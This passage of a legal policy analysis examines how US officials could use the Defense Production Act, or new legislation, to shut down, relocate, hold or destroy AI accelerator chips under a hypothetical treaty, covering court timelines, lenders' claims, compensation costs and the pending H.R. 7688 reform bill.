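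Officials could try a gentler order that allows the chips to run only at registered sites. The owner could then leave them switched off where they are or pay to move them. Because the order would formally limit only the chips' use, it would be contestable even for the racks. A judge might still treat it as a forced move if the owner had no realistic alternative.

Nothing in the table supports using an allocation order to compel an owner to destroy chips. Allocating something means deciding who gets it or what it is used for, and destroying a chip does neither.

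A program to retire chips would be harder to defend legally than the table suggests, because there would be no military need for the computing. Orders to stop using chips would become contestable at best, even for chips in crates or idle racks. The government would also have no reason to reserve capacity that nobody planned to use.

### Getting from "off" to "gone"

A few engineers at the cloud firm could carry out a shutdown order in an afternoon, but moving the chips would take weeks. If each server holds eight accelerators and weighs 130 kilograms, 30,000 accelerators fill 3,750 servers weighing almost 500 tonnes. Twenty-five crews, each removing ten servers a day, would need 15 working days, plus time to prepare a building with enough power and cooling.

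The government could probably use rated orders and allocation orders to get crews and trucks, but these orders would not give the movers a right to enter the building. Section 705 allows inspections, but section 101 has no clause that lets officials or their contractors enter and remove property, so they would need the cloud firm to let them in.

If the company refused, the government could prosecute it or ask a judge for an injunction under section 706. In either case, the company could challenge the order's legality before any chips were moved, whereas a company that complied first would have to do so during or after the move. A company that refused and lost in court could face criminal penalties. Officials could instead send armed agents, as they sometimes do with a search warrant, but they would then need legal authority for both the entry and the removal.

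### What lenders and customers could claim

Suppose the finance company owes its lenders $2 billion. Its 100,000 accelerators are worth $3.1 billion, so the lenders have a comfortable margin. If 30,000 chips go to a military site, those left in the data center are worth $2.17 billion. The lenders' claim on the relocated chips might survive the move, but they would have trouble repossessing them from a military base. Loan contracts often require the borrower to keep the collateral at an agreed location, so the lenders might declare a default and demand repayment.

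Section 707 might not protect the finance company from its lenders' demand for early repayment, since the section covers only "damages or penalties" and repaying a loan early is arguably neither. The government could reply that the demand results directly from complying with the order and penalizes the borrower for it. No court appears to have decided this question for a DPA order, so a finance company would want the government to settle with the lenders before the chips were removed.

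Officials might want to clear the liens so that the military could use the chips freely. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's order canceling liens and similar claims on Iranian assets in the United States. Carter issued that order under IEEPA, and it applied to a foreign government's property. The DPA has no comparable provision, and the summary of the tariff ruling calls *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow".

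The data center has only 10,000 idle chips, so taking 30,000 would also mean disconnecting 20,000 that customers are renting. At $2 per chip per hour, the cloud firm would lose $960,000 a day in revenue. Section 707 should protect the firm if customers sue over broken contracts, though a customer that had paid in advance could argue that it wants a refund, not damages.

Section 707 is less certain to cover negligence claims, such as one against movers who destroy a customer's half-trained model by pulling out the wrong storage drives. Some lawyers read *Hercules*, a 1994 appeals court decision in the Agent Orange litigation, as limiting the section to claims arising from changes to contracts. According to Goldberg, Judge Wilson wrote that he disagreed with *Hercules* if it meant that the section never covers injury claims. Another court might follow *Hercules*, especially if the damage came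 from carelessness that the order did not require.

A shutdown would cause many of the same customer losses as a move, but it would leave the hardware, the data and the lenders' collateral in place. If the order ended, the parties could restart the machines. After a move, they would have to bring everything back and find out which servers still worked.

### How fast a court could stop it

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and one issued without hearing from the government usually lasts up to 14 days. If the 30,000 chips took 15 working days to remove, an order in the first week would keep most of them in the building. The owner could make a strong case for urgency, since money might not restore a business that had lost its machines and its customers.

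Recent cases suggest that owners may not get a quick result in court. Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the Sable pipeline to restart on March 13, 2026, and it was pumping oil within days, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank. An earlier state court injunction barred the restart. Bloomberg Law's *Sable Pumps Oil as Court Order Barring Restart Remains in Place* (2026) reports that on March 17 the state judge declined to rule immediately on whether Wright's order overrode the injunction. On April 17, after oil had flowed for a month, the court ruled that it did not, the Governor of California (2026) announced.

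The federal case took longer. Bloomberg Government's *California Seeks to Block Energy Department Sable Restart Order* (2026) reported on May 4 that California had asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Wilson denied the request on August 19, which was 159 days after Wright's order. At the pace assumed above, the crews would have finished moving the chips more than four months before that ruling.

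Even an early win in court may not stop the government. Two trial courts ruled against the emergency tariffs in 2025, but courts put those rulings on hold during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By then the government had collected more than $200 billion. A court can order a tariff refunded, but it would have more trouble restoring a data center whose customers had moved to competitors.

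A chip owner would still be in a better position than California was, because the owner would be objecting to the removal of its own property, while California was challenging an order that the pipeline company wanted. The steel companies faced a similar threat in 1952, and a trial judge ruled in their favor about three weeks after the seizure. A judge who was unsure about the law might also let the government keep the chips switched off for a few weeks but forbid anyone to move them.

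The government might get much of what it wanted without a court ruling. "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", Baker wrote in a passage Rozenshtein quotes. A finance company with $2 billion in debt may not want to challenge an order in court while its lenders watch. It could instead encourage the cloud firm to offer the Defense Department 30,000 accelerators' worth of computing time in a secured part of the building. The chips would stay where they were, and the government could probably have ordered the firm to provide that computing time anyway.

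## What Congress would have to enact

If the finance company in the example turned down every offer, including one for computing time, the government would need a new law to take its chips. The quickest law to write would restore the requisition title that expired in 1953. That would help an army obtain chips it wanted to run, but it wouldn't help a program meant to keep them switched off.

### Why the 1950 wording would not be enough

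Section 201 applied only to property whose use was needed for national defense, which would probably rule out chips taken only to be locked away. It also required that the government have no other source of supply, so the availability of chips elsewhere was a reason not to take a particular owner's. That condition would not fit a treaty that aims to gather every large cluster, because the chips elsewhere would have to be collected too.

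The buyback rule for property the government no longer needs would also cause trouble. If the government took chips to keep them idle, their owner could argue that it no longer needed them as soon as they were in storage.

Congress could fix the first problem by adding a few words that let the President take property to prevent its use. But that power would be very broad, since officials can describe many machines as dangerous. Congress would have to write new limits based on danger, because it based the 1950 limits on scarcity.

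### When officials could act, and against whose chips

Congress would have to decide what event triggers the power. A declared national emergency is a weak check, because the President declares it. A treaty is a stronger check, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, but requiring one would leave the government unable to use the power against a dangerous project that appears before any treaty exists. A law could grant a broad power to gather clusters once a treaty is in force, and a narrow power to act before then against one named site for perhaps 60 days. The oil-sharing law of 1975, which requires a finding and sets a twelve-month limit, is a good model for the broad power.

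Congress could also require officials to find, for each site, that inspectors and remote monitoring would not be enough. In the example, the government would then probably leave the data center where it is and move only the distributor's stock, which would save it most of the cost.

The statute needs to limit how far Commerce can lower the size threshold. If the department could freely reduce the draft treaty's figure of 16 H100s as algorithms improved, the program might eventually cover a hobbyist with two chips. Congress could set a minimum and require a new vote to go below it.

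To avoid another argument over what "allocate" means, the law should expressly cover hardware that is installed, crated, in transit, leased or mortgaged, whether or not its owner has ever offered it for sale. It should also specify who must receive the order. When a cloud firm holds machines that a finance company owns and lenders have liens on, an order to only one of them would leave the others free to object.

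Owners would have time to avoid the law while Congress debated it. The finance company could split its 100,000 accelerators into 6,667 unconnected lots of at most 15 at separate addresses, each just below the treaty's threshold. That would be expensive, but selling some of the chips abroad might not be. Congress could discourage both by applying the law to the chips a company held on the day the bill was introduced.

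Servers also contain customers' data and models. Letting customers copy everything before the move would preserve a hospital's access to its records, but it would also let a dangerous project keep its model. The law could let customers retrieve their data by default and let officials withhold a particular model with a judge's approval.

### From switching off to destruction

The 1950 title treated taking property as a single act. A law for AI chips would work better if it listed each power separately and set stricter conditions for steps that are harder to undo.

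| Power | Can the owner recover? | A condition Congress could set |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Yes, usually within days | A written order with reasons |
| Remove and transport | Yes, at high cost | A finding that on-site monitoring would fail, and time to see a judge first |
| Hold for years | Only partly, because chips lose value | A yearly review |
| Destroy | No | A court's approval, with payment first |

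Removing chips also requires a right of entry, which Title I does not grant. Congress could let officials and their contractors enter with a warrant. It could model the removal power on the Communications Act, which already lets the President close a station and remove its equipment.

### Finding the chips and the people to move them

Officials can already use section 705 to ask companies where their chips are, but companies don't have to report this unless asked. A new law could require every owner above the threshold to register within 30 days and to get approval before moving any chips. It should also specify whether officials may give serial numbers and addresses to foreign inspectors.

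The main reform bill in Congress would narrow section 705, which lets the President demand information. H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so that the President could demand only necessary information. It would also bar him from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information, which might include the address of someone who keeps 20 H100s at home.

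Labor is a harder problem because all the large sites would need crews at the same time. This site's 90,000 racked accelerators fill 11,250 servers, and 25 crews working at the pace assumed earlier would need 45 working days to remove those servers, which is within the treaty's 120 days.

Congress could try to compel technicians to do the work, but they would have a serious objection under the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude. Congress could more easily require the cloud firm to provide paid help while leaving its employees free to quit. H.R. 7688 also offers a useful model. It would have Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security set up units of a National Defense Executive Reserve, made up of private experts who volunteer, train in advance and work for the government during an emergency, with a right to return to their old jobs. The departments could recruit engineers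 who know how to dismantle data centers, though the bill's sponsors did not have that use in mind.

### The cost of one data center

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the data center's 100,000 accelerators are worth $3.1 billion. Prices vary with the model, its age and the size of the order, so the table also includes a lower and a higher figure. It also uses the 1950 rule of paying 75 percent promptly when an owner disputed the price. The last two columns compare the full value with the DPA Fund's current carryover cap of $750 million and the $2 billion cap that H.R. 7688 proposes.

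| Price per chip | Full value | Paid promptly (75%) | Held back (25%) | Share $750 million would cover | Share $2 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.5 billion | $1.125 billion | $375 million | 50% | All of it |
| $31,000 | $3.1 billion | $2.325 billion | $775 million | 24% | 65% |
| $45,000 | $4.5 billion | $3.375 billion | $1.125 billion | 17% | 44% |

At $31,000 a chip, even the amount held back would exceed what the Fund may carry over today. The first payment alone would exceed the proposed $2 billion by $325 million.

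The cap is less of an obstacle than these figures suggest, because Congress could provide the $3.1 billion for the chips all at once. The cap would only stop officials from saving up that amount over several years. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies to the Fund's balance at the end of a fiscal year, excluding money that Congress provided that year and money already committed. Anything above the cap goes back to the Treasury. If Congress gave the Fund $4 billion and officials spent $3.1 billion on the chips, the other $900 million could stay in the Fund for the rest of that year. If it were still uncommitted a year later, the Fund would have to return $150 million.

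Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The example data center would use a tenth of that request, and a program that took a million accelerators at the same price would use all of it. The government is also running on stopgap funding, and Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reports that the September stopgap blocks new defense production starts.

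Taking only the use of the chips would not save the government money over a long period. At the assumed rental rate of $2 per chip per hour, using all 100,000 for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, so the rent would exceed the purchase price after 21 months. That rate includes electricity and staff, and it would fall as the chips aged, but buying would still cost less if the government kept the chips for decades.

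The valuation date could matter more than any of this. Suppose a treaty banning large training runs cuts the price of an accelerator from $31,000 to $12,000 before officials take 100,000 of them. The chips would be worth $1.2 billion if valued on the day of the taking, as the 1950 rule required, but $3.1 billion if valued on the day before the treaty became public. Using the lower figure would make the program affordable, but it would also let the government push down the price of what it is about to buy. Owners would certainly challenge that in court, so Congress should set the date in the statute.

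### Who gets the money

Congress wrote Title II with a single owner in mind, but an AI data center has several claimants. If the finance company owes its lenders $2 billion, the simplest rule would move their liens from the chips to the compensation. From a first payment of $2.325 billion, the lenders would receive $2 billion and the company $325 million. If the chips were valued at $15,000 each, the lenders would take the whole first payment of $1.125 billion and still be owed $875 million. Congress could spare them the wait for the rest of the compensation by requiring 100 percent payment at once and letting a court adjust the amount later.

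The cloud firm owns none of the chips, so it would get nothing under a rule that compensates only for property. But it would lose $3.84 million a day, or about $1.4 billion a year, in rent from the 80,000 accelerators its customers use. Congress could leave the firm to bear that loss or compensate it for a limited period while the firm finds another use for the building. If Congress pays nothing, cloud firms will have good reason to contest every order.

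### Enforcement and the courts

H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine for defying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000, about the price of three H100s. That would do little to deter a company hiding 1,000 accelerators worth $31 million. Forfeiture would be a much stronger deterrent. The government would pay for any registered chips it took, but an owner who deliberately hid chips would lose them without compensation. The law would have to require proof of intent, because a firm with 100,000 chips will honestly miscount some of them.

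The bill would also send every suit challenging an action under the DPA to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That would produce a single answer quickly, whereas trial judges in California have given conflicting signals on the Sable pipeline. But appeals courts normally review a written record and do not hear witnesses, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether monitoring would work at a particular site. An owner in Texas would also no longer be able to ask a local judge for a same-day order.

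For chips, the timing of judicial review matters more than the choice of court. Congress could let a shutdown take effect immediately but delay removal for 14 days, giving the owner time to ask a judge to block it. It could also bar officials from destroying anything until the last appeal has ended. The government would get the shutdown, which is its most urgent need, and a company that won its case would still have a data center.

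### Return, disposal and an end date

A law that lets officials hold chips for decades has to provide for chips that become worthless after a few years. Owners might want their chips back while the chips still have some value. Congress could let owners buy them back at the current price, but only for use at a registered site, and let officials destroy any chips that nobody reclaims.

The power to take chips and the power to keep them need separate end dates. Congress could let the first lapse after two years unless it voted to renew it, as it did with the 1950 title, and keep the custody rules in force for as long as the treaty lasts. If both powers expired on the same date, owners would sue for the return of their chips immediately afterward.

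### Buying chips from willing sellers

The government would not need most of this legislation if owners agreed to sell. Section 303 of the DPA, in Title III, already allows purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies that support industry essential to national defense. The President must first determine that a shortfall exists and that the aid meets the section's conditions. Officials can spend up to $50 million on one shortfall without an act of Congress, enough to buy about 1,600 accelerators at $31,000 each.

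Presidents often waive these limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump did so in each of his April 2026 energy determinations and President Biden did so in February 2023. H.R. 7688 would abolish the waiver, but it would also make large purchases easier in ordinary times by replacing the required act of Congress with a written notice and raising the threshold to $100 million.

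The available money is already going to energy projects. The 2025 budget law set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes plans to spend up to $425 million on 13 coal-fired power plants, $75 million on a coal export terminal, $50 million on power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million on a gas pipeline. If the Energy Department spends all of that, no more than $408 million will remain, enough for about 13,000 chips. The law gives no further direction on how to spend the money, so it doesn't reserve any for energy.

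The purpose of Title III is a bigger problem than the money. Section 303 covers goods that the government buys to use or resell, so it would not cover accelerators bought for permanent storage. Even if Congress changed that, a seller could spend the proceeds on new chips, so a purchase program would have to make sellers promise not to replace what they sold. An owner that expected the government to need every cluster could also hold out for a very high price.

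Buying shares in a company that owns chips, another form of Title III aid, might give officials some influence over the chips without buying them. In July 2025 the Defense Department relied on section 303 when it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and it could buy shares in a chip owner the same way. The example finance company's chips are worth about $1.1 billion more than its debts, so a 15 percent stake might cost around $165 million. H.R. 7688 would keep the government's stake below 15 percent, which is too small to order the chips moved over other shareholders' objections.

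The bill would make loans a stronger tool by requiring any company that borrowed from the government under Title III to give it a lien senior to all others. If the company defaulted, the government could collect the chips as any lender would. But the example company's existing lenders would then rank behind the government, which their contracts probably forbid. Both routes also work only if a company wants the government's money.

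### What the bills before Congress would do

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 to send H.R. 7688 to the full House. The bill's table of contents lists four titles: priorities and allocations, expansion of productive capacity, general provisions, and foreign investment. Its Title II is today's Title III renumbered, so a claim that Congress is "restoring Title II" could refer to either this title or the original Title II.

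In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, filed a version of it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same four titles and makes the same changes to Title I. Neither text includes a title on requisition or amends the allocation clause to include a power to take property.

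Both versions would mostly narrow Title I. They would strike "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the President would have to deem an order necessary. They would also let the President use Title I to control general distribution in the civilian market only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The control could last one year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

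The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition as a limit on all of Title I, but the bill adds it to section 101(b), which concerns only general distribution. Under the bill, an order for 30,000 chips from one data center would probably not need a declared emergency, but a program covering every large cluster would. Such a program would also have to end after about 18 months, unless a court let the President start a new period. Because presidents readily declare national emergencies, the time limit is the more serious obstacle for a treaty meant to last decades.

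One provision, however, would let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. The bill uses the foreign investment law's definition of critical technologies, which covers many export-controlled goods and probably includes advanced accelerators. Officials might use this waiver to set aside Commerce's rule that a company can refuse to sell equipment it keeps for its own use, so chip owners who welcome the rest of the bill have reason to oppose this provision. Officials would still have to persuade a court that section 101 covers such equipment.

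Neither version had become law by December 8, 2026. No senator had introduced a companion to H.R. 7688 by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee. The defense bill text dated December 8 by the U.S. House of Representatives has nine divisions, none of them named for the DPA, although a shorter DPA provision could fit in the one called "Other Matters".

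### Should a requisition power be ready in advance?

The best argument for a standing power is that Congress is slow. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the act that bound private companies, but the draft AI treaty allows only 120 days. China would also have reason to doubt an American promise to gather chips if no American official had the power to do it.

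A clear law could also protect owners. A President who believes that a disaster is close will probably use whatever statute is available. If that meant stretching the DPA's allocation power, the finance company might lose its chips without a set price, a payment deadline or a plan for their return. A requisition law would at least establish how much the company was owed.

Critics of the DPA think presidents already have too much power under it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" for both parties. The energy spending gives his argument some support. Roll Call calls the Act "a piggy bank of sorts" and reports that officials announced several of the projects alongside Republicans in competitive races, weeks before the midterm elections. The projects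 may be worthwhile, but a politician would gain far more from the power to choose which data centers to close than from the power to choose which pipelines to fund.

The next President would inherit the power too. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control" and jokes that a truly socialist president should read it carefully. Each party has already used the Act for purposes the other disliked.

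The dispute with Anthropic illustrates the fear of misuse. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that the company's chief executive had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. If officials could have requisitioned the servers that Claude runs on, their threats would have been far stronger, and the company might have given in before any court heard the case.

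Officials could show favoritism in choosing whose chips to exempt as well as whose to seize. H.R. 7688 would deny Title III aid to a company in which the President, the Vice President, a member of the committee that oversees the Act or one of their close relatives owns at least 20 percent. A requisition law would need a similar rule, because sparing a relative's data center while closing its competitors could be worth more than a subsidy.

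Even if the government never used the power, lenders would charge more for loans secured by chips it might take. An extra percentage point on the finance company's $2 billion debt would cost it $20 million a year. Clear rules for paying lenders would reduce the extra interest but probably not eliminate it.

The fear of misuse is a strong reason not to give any President a requisition power that he can activate alone, but a weaker objection to a law that Congress writes now and that takes effect only when the Senate approves a treaty or both houses vote to activate it. If the government took chips for safety reasons, the law could also forbid it to run them, so officials would have much less reason to invent a danger. In the meantime, Congress could enact the registration requirement for large clusters, since any later program would need that information and registration takes nothing from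 the owners.
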